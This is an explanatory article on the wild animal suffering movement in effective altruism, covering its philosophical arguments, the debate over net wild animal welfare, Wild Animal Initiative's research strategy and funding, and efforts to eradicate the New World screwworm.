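# The wild animal suffering movement in effective altruism

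## Origins of the movement and the claim that suffering outweighs happiness in nature

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that do not live under direct human control. Humans cause some of it, but hunger, disease, parasites, cold and predators also cause a great deal. A small movement of philosophers, economists, biologists and activists holds that people should learn to reduce this suffering, whatever its cause. The movement developed largely within effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with limited resources. The movement's central moral idea is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Its members reject speciesism, which means giving an individual's interests less weight because of its species.

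Many in the movement have also made the bolder claim that nature contains more suffering than happiness or, in their terms, that the net welfare of wild animals (good experiences minus bad ones) is negative. This claim gave the movement much of its early urgency, but the evidence for it is weaker than the movement's early writings suggest.

### How the movement began

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng wrote one of the first academic papers on wild animal suffering, "Towards Welfare Biology", in 1995. Ng defined welfare biology as the study of living things and their environment with respect to their welfare. According to Groff's talk *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Ng asked which animals have good or bad experiences, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and what people can do for them. Ng concluded that suffering must exceed enjoyment and called this conclusion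 the Buddhist Premise.

Few people took this up for a decade. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to bring animals into modern ethics, had said in 1973 that people should leave wildlife alone because interference would probably add to the suffering. In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, Brian Tomasik, a reader of Singer, describes growing up as an environmentalist and assuming that preserving habitats helped animals. In July 2005, Tomasik read that insects might be sentient, and by October was writing to ask Singer whether a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total of happiness and suffering, would then have to support destroying the rainforest. A footnote in a paper on human diets then led Tomasik to Ng's work.

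Tomasik's best-known essay, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, followed in July 2009. Tomasik (2009) advised activists to spread concern for wild animals instead of trying to redesign ecosystems, chiefly because Tomasik feared what humans with far greater technical power might later do. The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta had by then joined the discussion, more or less by accident. Horta wrote to Tomasik in early 2008 to cite an essay on vegetarianism, and the exchange turned to wild animals. A Facebook group that Tomasik started in 2010 had 1,370 members by August 2015.

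Tomasik and Horta both wanted an organisation for the cause, but Tomasik had no time to run one. Horta went ahead with friends, and in 2012 he, Daniel Dorado and Leah McKelvie founded Animal Ethics. It is a small charity, with revenue of about $170,000 in 2025. Animal Ethics says its mission is to persuade the public, especially academics and animal advocates, to reject speciesism and respect all sentient beings. After some years of general awareness-raising, it also began to promote academic research on wild animals. Its staff and volunteers publish in more than a dozen languages, run courses, make documentaries and have produced a textbook, *Introduction to Wild Animal Suffering*, which covers welfare biology and the usual objections. Recently the charity has focused on India, China and Japan. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, listed Animal Ethics as a "Standout Charity"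 from 2015 to 2017 but found its impact difficult to measure, since it aims to change attitudes in ways that might help animals only much later.

### The moral argument

The argument starts from the claim that sentience is enough for moral concern, which Horta (2015) defends in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*. People who deny animals full consideration usually point to complex thought, bonds of solidarity among humans, or power. But babies lack complex thought, and some humans have no allies or power. Anyone who wants to give those humans full consideration needs another criterion, and Horta's is whether our decisions can make things go better or worse for the individual. Animals that feel pain meet this criterion, so it is speciesist to hold that a harm matters when a human suffers it but not when a fox does.

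The next claim is that the cause of suffering does not change how bad it is for the sufferer. A deer that starves in a hard winter is no better off than one that starves because a fence has cut it off from food. Most people think rich countries should help fight disease in poor ones, whether or not the rich countries caused it. Horta argues in *Making a Stand for Animals* that the same reasoning extends to wild animals. Some philosophers, including Clare Palmer, disagree because they think the duty to help depends on a relationship. On their view, we owe care to animals we keep or use, but not to wild animals with which we have no such relationship. Tomasik answers that someone who cares about animals because suffering is bad, and not just to keep a clean conscience, has no reason to limit that concern to farmed animals. This reply will persuade people who already think the suffering itself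 is the problem, but a defender of special ties can grant that the starving deer is in a terrible state and still deny that anyone has a duty to feed it.

These two claims imply that wild animals are entitled to help wherever it does more good than harm. Horta specifies that people should act where they can reduce harm overall, and not where relieving some animals' suffering would cause worse suffering elsewhere. Some environmental philosophers reject the conclusion because they value ecosystems and species, and count individuals only as parts of them. Horta responds that these philosophers do not apply this principle to humans, who disturb ecosystems more than any other animal. Applied consistently, it would require culling humans. This objection shows that their position is inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that ecosystems have no value. Against people who value both ecosystems and individual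 animals, Horta argues that the suffering of trillions of animals must at some point outweigh the value of an ecosystem.

### Numbers, short lives and early death

None of the claims so far depends on whether the average wild animal's life is good or bad. The argument that it is bad starts from the fact that most wild animals are small invertebrates, so a gazelle, for example, is very untypical. The journal version of *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015) cites an estimate of about 10^18 insects and a similar number of copepods, which are tiny crustaceans.

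Small animals have short lives and many young. An adult horn fly lives two to four weeks, and small mammals and birds live one to three years as adults. A bullfrog may lay 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season, and a scallop two million. If a population stays the same size, each parent leaves on average one survivor, and the rest die before reproducing. Biologists traditionally called this way of reproducing r-selection and contrasted it with K-selection, in which parents raise few young with much care. (The letters come from the equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r is the rate of reproduction and K is the number of animals the habitat can support.) Life-history theorists have since criticised much of the theory behind these terms, but Horta's argument relies only on the fact that most animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young.

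A fish that hatches, fails to find food and dies within days has had little pleasure and a painful death. If most sentient animals live like that, most lives are bad, and Horta concludes that suffering vastly outweighs well-being. Horta also thinks this was almost inevitable, because resources are limited and natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, so more animals come into existence than the resources can feed. In 2009, Tomasik also argued from a personal willingness to give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild. An animal that lives for a month has far less to set against that pain.

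It is unclear how many young animals can feel anything when they die, and many die as eggs. A 2005 review by the European Food Safety Authority, which Tomasik uses, found that most fish and amphibian larvae are poorly developed at hatching, though the better-developed species may be aware some time before hatching. Horta concedes that many young animals die before they are sentient, have only dim experiences, or die fast. Both writers respond by appealing to the large number of animals. Tomasik multiplies the chance that small animals suffer by their number, and the product is enormous even when the chance is low. That is a fair reason to take insects seriously, but it cannot show that their suffering outweighs their happiness, because the same multiplication applies to any pleasures they have.

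Michael Plant, a philosopher in effective altruism, criticized the argument in detail in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* (2016). Tomasik opens with a zebra that a lioness takes five or six minutes to kill. Plant responds that a zebra may live 25 years, so for those minutes to cancel out a pleasant life, each would have to be over two million times as intense as the average minute before it. He also accuses Tomasik of a bait and switch, because Tomasik evokes sympathy with a zebra but relies on the number of insects, and the animals with the shortest lives are also the least likely to feel much. Finally, Plant argues that the claim can't be tested. People who disagree about which of two buckets holds more water can weigh them, but there is no comparable way to measure a zebra's happiness.

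Tomasik answered that there is no fact about how intense a pain is compared with a pleasure, so people have to choose a measure, and the choice is a moral one. Plant objected that this undercuts the original essay, which reads as a factual claim about how much suffering there is. The objection seems right. In a later exchange under Groff's 2019 summary of the work on Ng's model, Tomasik wrote that suffering obviously dominates because no amount of pleasure elsewhere can outweigh extreme, unbearable suffering. People who hold that value will find nature bad on balance almost regardless of the biology, but persuading others will take a different argument.

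### Ng's model and its correction

Ng's 1995 paper seemed to derive the Buddhist Premise, the claim that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature, from assumptions about evolution. Enjoyment rewards behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, and suffering punishes behaviour that does not. Both must use resources, such as energy or attention, or selection would have made them limitless. Each extra unit of resources produces less additional feeling than the one before, so the curve of feeling against resources used is concave, meaning that it flattens out. Ng assumed that this curve is much the same for enjoyment and suffering.

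Now suppose n animals fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment, which uses resources C_E, and failure brings suffering, which uses resources C_S. Selection favours the widest gap between how success and failure feel. But an animal is n times as likely to fail as to succeed, so a given amount of suffering uses n times as much of its expected resources as the same amount of enjoyment. The few that succeed therefore feel enjoyment more strongly than the many that fail feel suffering, and it is not obvious whether total enjoyment or total suffering is greater.

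*Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) showed that suffering is guaranteed to exceed enjoyment if the square of the curve is concave, correcting Ng's earlier view that a concave curve was enough. At the optimum, the slopes of the curve f satisfy f′(C_S) = n f′(C_E). Suffering exceeds enjoyment when n f(C_S) > f(C_E). Substituting for n turns this condition into f(C_S) f′(C_S) > f(C_E) f′(C_E), where f times f′ is half the slope of f². Since C_S is smaller than C_E, the inequality holds if f² gets flatter as costs rise. The curves C^0.3, C^0.5 and C^0.7 are all concave, but the first yields more suffering, the second an exact tie and the third more enjoyment.

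To illustrate, Groff and Ng chose a logarithmic curve. Selection then maximises

ln(αC_E + 1) + ln(αC_S + 1), subject to M = (C_E + nC_S)/(n + 1),

where M is the average budget per animal and α scales feeling to cost. The solution gives each successful animal an enjoyment of ln[(αM + 1)(n + 1)/2] and each failing one a suffering of ln[(αM + 1)(n + 1)/(2n)]. Suffering minus enjoyment, averaged over all the animals, is

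[(n − 1) ln((αM + 1)(n + 1)/2) − n ln n] / (n + 1).

A positive result means that suffering dominates.

| Failures per success (n) | αM | Suffering of each failing animal | Enjoyment of each successful animal | Suffering minus enjoyment, per animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.79 | +0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.62 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.70 | 5.31 | +0.64 |

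With αM at 1, enjoyment exceeds suffering even when a hundred animals fail for each one that succeeds. With αM at 3, suffering exceeds enjoyment at both failure rates, and by much more at the higher one. For very large n the result approaches ln((αM + 1)/2), so which is greater depends on whether αM is above or below 1, and nobody knows how to measure αM. Early death alone therefore does not establish whether suffering outweighs enjoyment. Groff warns against drawing further conclusions from the exercise. The logarithm is a guess, based on analogy with human perception and with studies of income and happiness, and the meaning of M is open to interpretation.

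The correction does not affect Ng's informal argument, which rests on the large number of animals that die young. It should have had a larger effect on the literature, since Groff found that many writings on wild animals cited Ng's result, or cited several sources that all led back to it. Tomasik said in 2019 that the model had always seemed to him an extremely weak argument, but his 2015 article quotes Ng's conclusion without mentioning this weakness.

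### Are wild lives often good?

The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit have made the fullest case against the claim that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), they argue that writers on the subject have replaced an idyllic picture of nature with a hellish one that is no better supported by evidence. They say that many predators kill quickly and that a hunted animal may feel less pain than an onlooker supposes. Rats that meet a cat become less sensitive to pain, for example, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. Browning and Veit also argue that the usual accounts of suffering in nature leave out daily pleasures, such as eating when hungry, warming up in a den, playing, exploring, courting and grooming. They suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existence has a reason to preserve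 it.

Browning and Veit's best point is that even if most lives are bad, most experience may not be, because the survivors live so much longer. They use Horta's example of an Atlantic cod that lays two million eggs, two of which reach adulthood. If a tenth of the eggs hatch, the hatchlings count at a tenth of full sentience, and each suffers for ten seconds, the total is 200,000 seconds of intense suffering, or about 2.3 days. The two survivors live 16 years each. Even if their pleasure is only a thousandth as intense as that suffering, it adds up to about five times as much (Browning and Veit print "over 8x", which does not follow from their inputs).

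The example does show that counting deaths is not enough, but its result depends heavily on how long each hatchling is assumed to suffer. If each suffered for a little over 50 seconds instead of ten, suffering would equal happiness, and if each starved for an hour, suffering would far exceed it. This is consistent with Browning and Veit's position, since they make no strong claim about the true balance and say that without measurements both camps are relying on intuition.

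They also raise a possibility that follows from the corrected model. If most of the young are doomed whatever they do, intense suffering would burden them without any benefit, so selection may have dulled it. Lukas Gloor, an early collaborator of Tomasik's, calls this the "Evening Out Argument" and thinks some effective altruists rely on it too heavily. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, allows that it may hold for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and have only to mate, so an injured leg hardly matters to them. Baby sea turtles are different because, although most die early, one that survives may need its flippers for another 50 to 80 years, and pain teaches it to protect them. Selection works through the survivors and has no way to delay pain until the dangerous weeks on the beach and in the shallows have passed.

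Hunger raises a separate problem for the argument, which treats suffering as a lesson that is useless if the animal cannot avoid the harm. Hunger instead works continuously to keep an animal looking for food, and an animal that stopped feeling it because it was always hungry would stop foraging and die. Gloor adds that the pain of internal parasites and old age persists because it does little to stop animals from breeding. None of this proves that nature is bad on balance, and Gloor does not say so, advising people to stay uncertain or study representative animals closely. One reader remarked that scientists in the field give such theoretical arguments little weight anyway, while another doubted that observing animals would lead to a more reliable verdict.

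### What the case for helping needs

Whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature matters less to the movement than the intensity of the debate suggests. Plant observes that helping is justified as long as there is some suffering that people can remove at reasonable cost. The claim that there is much suffering people could reduce is far weaker than the claim that suffering outweighs happiness, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies that there is much suffering. Browning and Veit accept it outright. Michelle Graham, a Wild Animal Initiative researcher who took part in the discussion after Groff's talk, pointed out that the average person may well have a good life, yet nobody concludes that human welfare needs no more work. Horta had also argued that the case for helping would hold even if happiness outweighed suffering. An egalitarian would still object to a world in which some animals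 flourish and others know almost nothing but pain, and a utilitarian would still want less pain if the happiness stayed the same.

Whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature matters for decisions that change how many animals exist. Having fewer wild animals is an improvement if most of their lives are bad. The loss of a habitat might then even count as a benefit, though it would be a harm if most of those lives were good. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* treats the net welfare of the affected animals as a crucial consideration in judging past interventions, and as a question for research. The question can also arise when the aim is only to help existing animals. Vaccinating foxes against a painful disease also leaves more of them alive to breed, and whether that is a further gain depends on how good their cubs' lives are.

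## Wild Animal Initiative and the attempt to build a science

Two small groups concerned with wild animals, Utility Farm and Wild-Animal Suffering Research, merged in January 2019 to form Wild Animal Initiative. At the time, very few scientists were studying how good wild animals' lives are, and nobody knows, for example, how good a fox cub's life is. The new charity set out to found an academic field rather than starting with vaccines or contraceptives. It calls this field wild animal welfare science, which combines ecology with the existing science of animal welfare.

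### Why the field came first

Cameron Meyer Shorb, the executive director, defended this choice in late 2025 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, in reply to a critical post called *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?*. Shorb thinks biologists do not yet know how to evaluate most interventions, meaning deliberate changes to wild animals' conditions, numbers or biology that are made to improve their welfare. They would have to compare the welfare of very different species and predict the effects on animals that nobody meant to help. They would also have to allow for compensatory mortality. If a vaccine saves a hundred foxes but food is limited, for example, other foxes may starve instead. Shorb adds that people can judge a few interventions with confidence, but only because they affect few animals or work only in narrow conditions. Abraham Rowe,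 who helped launch the charity, expected at the time to wait more than 50 years for a large-scale intervention worth getting excited about.

Wild Animal Initiative trains a small research staff of its own, but it funds universities rather than hiring more biologists. Luke Hecht, a molecular ecologist who has worked there from the start and is now its science director, says this is because universities already have laboratories, field sites and a culture of peer review, and because policymakers are more likely to trust their research.

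*A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare*, a survey of five organisations by Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, lists three preconditions for helping wild animals on a large scale. Valid measurement means knowing how to measure welfare and what raises or lowers it. Technical ability means having the tools and skill to intervene widely without much unintended harm. Stakeholder buy-in means the consent of those who could block an intervention, such as governments, and the cooperation of those who would carry it out.

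A project can meet some of these conditions but not others. Europe has eliminated most rabies in its wildlife, so the technique and official consent exist there, but there is still no accepted way to measure whether the foxes, or the animals they eat, are better off. Wild Animal Initiative works mainly on measurement and on buy-in among academics, whom it expects policymakers to consult later. Rethink Priorities found little work in the movement on technical ability and little outreach beyond academics.

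### Measuring how a wild animal feels

Ecologists usually count animals and record how many survive and breed. That reveals little about welfare because animals can survive while chronically in an unpleasant state, according to *A Ten-Stage Protocol for Assessing the Welfare of Individual Non-Captive Wild Animals*, which uses free-roaming horses as its example. Welfare scientists study animals' feelings, but rarely in the wild. Michaël Beaulieu, Wild Animal Initiative's research manager, sampled eight journals from 2013 to 2022. Only 6% of the studies in the welfare journals covered wild animals, and only 1% of those in the conservation journals mentioned a term related to welfare.

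Nobody can observe a feeling directly, so researchers look for indicators, which are behaviours or bodily changes that should vary with it. Candidates include calls, posture, fat reserves, and hormones in droppings or feathers. Many reflect arousal (how stirred up the animal is) better than valence (whether the experience is good or bad). Stress hormones, for example, can rise when an animal mates as well as when it flees. Beaulieu's review of physiological markers, which Wild Animal Initiative summarises, recommends repeating measurements and combining several kinds.

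Researchers then have to validate the indicator by exposing animals to conditions that ought to feel good or bad and checking that it responds. Carl Soulsbury of the University of Lincoln plans to do something similar for insects, with funding from Wild Animal Initiative (*13 new research grants awarded*, 2026). His team will record chemical signs of stress, fat reserves and movement in cockroaches, crickets and carrion beetles, and compare the results with a cognitive bias test. In such a test, an animal typically learns to associate one signal with something good and another with something bad, and then meets a signal halfway between the two. Animals in a poor state tend to react to it as they would to the bad signal. The team will then try the most practical measures on wild carrion beetles to see whether they work outdoors.

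Validation can't remove all the doubt, because it starts from a human judgement about what an animal finds unpleasant, and an insect might react pessimistically without feeling anything. A good indicator may show that sparrows fare better in one park than in another. But to say whether a sparrow's whole life is worth living, researchers need a scale with a zero point, on which good days can offset bad ones, and it is unclear whether welfare has such a scale.

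If it does, age matters a great deal. Most wild animals die young, and Hecht (2021), in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare*, points out that a juvenile's short life is not simply a small piece of a typical adult life. Its days may be much worse, or better. Hecht's answer is welfare expectancy, which works like life expectancy but adds up welfare instead of time:

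W = Σ lₓwₓ

Here lₓ is the share of animals that survive from birth to age x, and wₓ is the average welfare of animals at that age.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hatchlings, 990 live for two days at a welfare of −5 a day, and ten live for 365 days at +1 a day. The short-lived hatchlings contribute −9,900 and the survivors +3,650, for a total of −6,250, or −6.25 per hatchling. If the short-lived hatchlings' welfare is only −1 a day, they contribute −1,980 and the total becomes +1,670. With the same death rate and the same lives for the survivors, the total is positive when the short-lived hatchlings' welfare is above about −1.84 a day and negative when it is below.

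The sum can also suggest where help would do the most good. In the harsher version, raising the short-lived hatchlings' welfare from −5 to −4 for their two days adds 1,980. Raising the survivors' welfare from +1 to +1.5 for their year adds slightly less, 1,825. Wild Animal Initiative's *Age-specific survivorship frames the expected value of wild animal welfare* (2019) proposed using the idea this way, especially for interventions and natural pressures, such as predation, that mostly affect animals of a particular age.

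Browning and Veit used Horta's example of the Atlantic cod to argue that the survivors' pleasures might outweigh the suffering of the young. The example leads to a calculation of the same form, with the same weakness. Biologists can estimate how many animals survive to each age, but they have no comparable figures for welfare, least of all for animals that die within days of hatching. Welfare expectancy therefore cannot yet settle whether nature contains more suffering than happiness, though it shows which measurements would help.

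### What the grants have paid for

By November 2025, Wild Animal Initiative had awarded grants to 84 research teams. Its own staff had published seven peer-reviewed papers, which had 65 citations in total, and its online research community had nearly 600 members. In June 2026 it awarded 13 more grants, totaling $727,658. It had received about 400 expressions of interest and, according to staff member Cat Kerr, invited 53 of those applicants to write full proposals.

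One of the funded studies, still under way, comes close to testing an intervention. Its researchers are studying how intestinal worms affect the welfare of wild mice and whether diet changes the effect. They deworm some of the mice and expect the treated animals to fare better. If that happens, the study will have found both a harm and a way to relieve it, at least for those mice.

The charity's first in-house field study examines whether the calls of house sparrows in towns can indicate the birds' welfare. The team is interested in calls because recording them doesn't disturb the birds and a similar method might work for other species. Kerr reports that the team finished its fieldwork in 2025 and published a first paper connected with the project. It is not yet known whether the calls track welfare.

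Several of the 2026 grants concern decisions that people already make about wild animals. Emily Mackevicius of the Basis Research Institute has $100,000 to test whether signs of mood known from laboratory rats, such as ultrasonic calls and body temperature, also indicate mood in city rats, and then to find which features of their surroundings go with good or bad experiences. Dale Nimmo of Charles Sturt University in Australia will study bush rats before and after planned forest burns and compare them with rats in unburnt forest. Nimmo hopes to learn how fire managers can leave refuges and escape routes.

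Five of the 13 projects are about insects, crustaceans or molluscs, and those five received about 29% of the money. That is a large share for animal research, but a small one for a movement that counts individual animals. Vasco Grilo, who writes about animal welfare on the EA Forum, has asked how the field will account for effects on the most numerous animals, such as those in the soil. Hecht agrees that it must eventually, but thinks the science has to advance a good deal first and that limited interventions can go ahead in the meantime. Grilo replied that the best way to become able to help any group of animals is usually to work with that group in mind.

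### Three phases and a new sequence of grants

Hecht divides the charity's work into three phases. From 2019 to about 2023 it mainly sought recognition. It asked ecologists to consider what the behaviour and physiology they already studied showed about welfare, and asked scientists who worked with captive animals to adapt their methods for the wild. Grants, which began in 2021, made these requests more attractive, and even unsuccessful applicants had to engage with the charity's ideas to write a proposal. From 2023 to 2026 it focused more on what distinguished the field, including very abundant animals and the more important causes of suffering.

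In the third phase, which began in 2026, Wild Animal Initiative wants projects to build on one another. It has replaced its Challenge and Discovery grants with a sequence, described on its *Grants* page, that is meant to lead from a new idea to a tested intervention.

| Grant | What it pays for | What usually comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Observation or a pilot study that yields a hypothesis | Little; the species and its problems may be poorly understood |
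| Validation | Tests of whether an indicator responds to good and bad conditions | Reasonable knowledge of the species' biology |
| Welfare Ecology | Studies of how welfare relates to ecological conditions | An experienced team, and validated indicators for the species or a close relative |
| Intervention (from 2027) | Developing and testing ways to improve welfare | Several Welfare Ecology projects |

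Grantees must also publish a paper, or at least a preprint, within a year of finishing, and they need that publication to get a second grant. These rules should help researchers share results sooner, but a team that starts with a Seed Grant is probably still many years away from an Intervention Grant.

### When will any animal benefit?

Shorb's 2025 reply answered a post by a critic named Siobhan, who supports research on wild animals but could find no intervention, policy change or measurable improvement that the charity's work had produced. Siobhan asked when the first one would come and what would show that the strategy had failed. In 2026 Siobhan made the complaint more strongly, arguing that after seven years and many millions of dollars, the charity could not point to a single animal whose welfare had improved, most of its funded projects had published nothing, and few of them built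 on each other.

Hecht accepts most of the facts but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. Recruiting a doctoral student or getting a permit can take months, fieldwork has to wait for the right season, and journals are slow. The early projects were scattered because the charity chose to try many species and methods and meet many scientists. Hecht thinks an earlier push for interventions might have produced some small ones but prevented a respected field from developing. Shorb concedes that the record would be extremely disappointing if the charity had spent those years looking for interventions to use as soon as possible, but says it never tried to do that.

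Hecht has also said what success would look like; otherwise this reply would excuse any amount of delay. Hecht would consider the field self-sustaining when it has at least two of a regular conference, a dedicated journal and a professional society, when most of its funding, say more than $1 million a year, comes from elsewhere, and when its priorities still favour helping as many animals as possible. Hecht expects this to take 15 to 20 years from 2019, and thinks it could need another five years at $5 million a year or ten at $3 million, so about $25–30 million more. Donors can check most of this, but the criteria test whether academics have organised themselves, and the field could meet them without animals being any better off.

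In late 2025, Shorb also estimated when interventions would be ready. The earliest, advice on bird-friendly gardens, was one or two years away, and rodent fertility control was four to seven. For the garden advice, Ross MacLeod and colleagues are testing whether the temperature of a bird's eye, measured with a thermal camera, reflects its welfare. If it does, they can apply the measure to more than ten years of data from 54 garden-like sites where they varied the feeders, fences and hedges. Siobhan thought a study of bird feeders was far too little for the money spent, and noted that many things had to go right for the rodent project to work. Rowe was more hopeful and now expects good interventions within a few years, partly because he worries less than he did about understanding every side effect.

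A former employee of the charity asked Siobhan why the same objection did not apply to cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells and has also received millions in funding without yet replacing much slaughter. Siobhan replied that cultivated meat already exists. Someone had made a crude and very expensive burger by about 2013, before effective altruists put serious money in, and regulators in several countries have since approved products. Funders can track how costs fall and production grows. Wild Animal Initiative, by contrast, was still trying to identify both the problems and the remedies.

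The former employee answered that some remedies for wild animals are just as concrete. Contraceptives for rodents already work in the laboratory, and a product fit for wide use might take five to eight years. Three to five years of research might show whether preventing birds from flying into windows does more good than harm, and a wildlife vaccination programme, if it worked out, might be ready within ten years. The former employee also thinks that nobody can judge cultivated meat without the science that Wild Animal Initiative is building, because ending factory farming would change how people use vast areas of land, which would affect enormous numbers of wild animals. How much this matters to someone depends on whether they count every indirect effect.

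The comparison works well for rodent contraception, but it also supports Siobhan's argument. If a promising product already exists, a donor can pay to develop it without founding a discipline, and Siobhan argued that research on wildlife contraception, bird diseases and fish welfare was under way before the charity existed. Hecht's case for a new field is stronger for wild fish and invertebrates, where far less is known and no quick remedy is expected. However, only about a third of the June 2026 money went to projects on those animals, so the charity's best argument doesn't apply to most of that round. Some of the other projects may produce methods that are also useful for fish and invertebrates.

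Shorb said field-building would be the wrong approach if someone found a way to help trillions of wild animals without further research, or if public opinion changed so fast that a field developed by itself. Shorb thought the most plausible threat to the strategy was that AI would change research so much that academia became irrelevant, but knew of no strategy better suited to that uncertainty.

### A recommendation without an estimate of animals helped

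Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025) recommends the charity to donors, as the evaluator has done every year since 2021, but gives no figure for animals helped per dollar. The evaluator usually estimates how many days of intense pain a dollar prevents, but it could not do so reliably for such indirect work, so it counted outputs instead. It estimates that for each $1 million Wild Animal Initiative spends across all its programmes, grantees complete five projects, publish four papers and validate one new measure of welfare, while the charity's own researchers complete two projects and publish two papers.

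The evaluator then guessed how far such outputs might speed up the field, and how much suffering a faster field might one day prevent. It ran this model many times with different assumptions. Even under the more conservative ones, the charity was plausibly competitive with others that help animals directly. The evaluator gave the model little weight because the guesses largely determine the result. Its recommendation rests mainly on the argument that nobody can design large interventions without better measures, and that a field could fill the gaps but no single charity could. Experts it consulted agreed that the lack of measures was a bottleneck, though they disagreed about some other parts of the plan.

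Animal Charity Evaluators also lists its doubts. It found no evidence yet that researchers widely use the new measures, and little evidence that Wild Animal Initiative's events lead to independent collaborations. It credits the charity's own staff with validating two measures, but one of them, welfare expectancy, is a way to combine measurements rather than take them. Even good science will help animals only if governments, wildlife managers and campaigners act on it, which is largely outside the charity's control.

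### Dependence on a few funders

Wild Animal Initiative had a budget of $3.8 million in 2025 and a target of $4.1 million for 2026, about twice what it spent in 2022. This is a large sum for the movement, though a small one for a scientific field. Katz and colleagues (2026) report in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* that it receives most of the funding for the five groups they covered, and argue that the movement should diversify beyond academic research. Academics who study wild animal welfare depend on it because hardly anyone else funds research under that name.

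Wild Animal Initiative relied for years on Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $3.5 million in 2021 and later another $2.5 million for research grants and fellowships, and eventually provided about half of the charity's budget. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding work on wild animals. The charity then planned to cut its 2025 grants to researchers from $2 million to $670,000, according to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*.

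The Navigation Fund, a new foundation, made a non-binding commitment to replace the lost money until the end of 2026. Wild Animal Initiative was to receive about $1 million to cover the six months after its last Open Philanthropy grant ran out in June 2026. The fund planned to decide late in 2026 whether to continue through 2027. In 2024, Shorb had guessed that support was more likely than not for 2027, but less likely than not for 2028. The charity has some protection because its net assets for 2024 exceeded two years' spending, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. It aims to cover its whole budget without either funder by the end of 2027.

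## Screwworm eradication, rodent fertility control and the objections to intervening in nature

Some people in the movement think the New World screwworm causes such severe harm that they need not wait for a mature science of wild animal welfare before trying to stop it. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat warm-blooded animals alive. In 2024, volunteers founded Screwworm Free Future, which wants governments to eradicate the fly from South America.

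### What the fly does and how people got rid of it

A female screwworm lays 200 to 400 eggs at a wound, which can be as small as a tick bite. Screwworm Free Future's *Launching Screwworm-Free Future* describes how the larvae hatch within a day and feed for five to seven days, tearing the flesh with hooked mouths and releasing enzymes that liquefy it. The growing wound attracts more females, which lay more eggs. The host stops eating, leaves its herd and bites at the wound. Untreated animals often die of infection, fluid loss or exhaustion. Farmers can save cattle by cutting the wound open and pulling out the larvae, usually without anaesthetic, but nobody has a proven way to treat wild deer (Davies 2026, *Screwworm spread across Texas threatens livestock — and millions of wild deer*).

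The sterile insect technique works because female screwworms mate only once. Workers breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them to mate with wild ones. Suppose each wild female would normally leave five daughters, and sterile males outnumber fertile ones by nine to one. If the males compete equally, only a tenth of females mate with a fertile male, so the next generation is half the size. Releasing the same number of sterile males again doubles the ratio to 18 to one, and if the releases continue, the third generation is less than 1% of the original population. In practice, factory males compete badly, which is why the programmes need so many. Fernando Moreno and a co-author who had recently left Screwworm Free Future cite an estimate that only about 1.7% of them mate at all.

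The United States considered the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966 but still recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026). The country and its neighbours then pushed the fly south until North and Central America were free of it in 2006. Continuously releasing sterile flies in Panama, which cost over $15 million a year, kept it from returning.

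That barrier failed in stages. Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future's executive director, says in Gene Drive Network's *A Conversation with Maximillian Seunik, Screwworm Free Future* that the outbreak began in about 2021. Gibbs dates it from 2023, and the group has said that containment failed in 2024. Seunik blames pandemic disruption at the only remaining fly factory, the movement of animals through the Darién jungle, new cattle pasture near the barrier and warmer winters. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, adds organised crime.

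By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 screwworm cases in animals and 2,850 in humans. The first US case, on 3 June, was a three-week-old calf in Texas. Charles (2026) reports in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* that the US had more than 100 further cases in November, over half its total so far, while Mexico still had more than 1,500 active cases. A Texas factory due to open in April 2027 will be able to release 300 million sterile flies a week.

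Wild animals hardly appear in these figures because most infected deer die unseen, while ranchers inspect their cattle for wounds. Officials confirmed the first wild case of the US outbreak only in October, in an elk that a hunter had shot (Falconer 2026, *New World screwworm spreads to Texas wildlife, raising outbreak concerns*).

### A gene drive for South America

Screwworm is harder to eradicate in South America, where it is native and warm forests let it breed all year. In the United States, winter killed most of the flies. Uruguay planned a ten-year, $114 million programme to release sterile flies, but had to postpone it because the sterile flies went to Panama instead.

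Screwworm Free Future therefore puts much of its hope in gene drives. An ordinary gene variant passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. In an ideal case, where copying never fails and carriers breed normally, the share p of ordinary copies falls to p² each generation. A drive that starts in 0.1% of copies would reach 64% after ten generations, because p would fall from 0.999 to 0.999^1024, or about 0.36. If the drive also makes females infertile, the population collapses as the drive spreads, but the infertility slows the spread and some flies may develop resistance.

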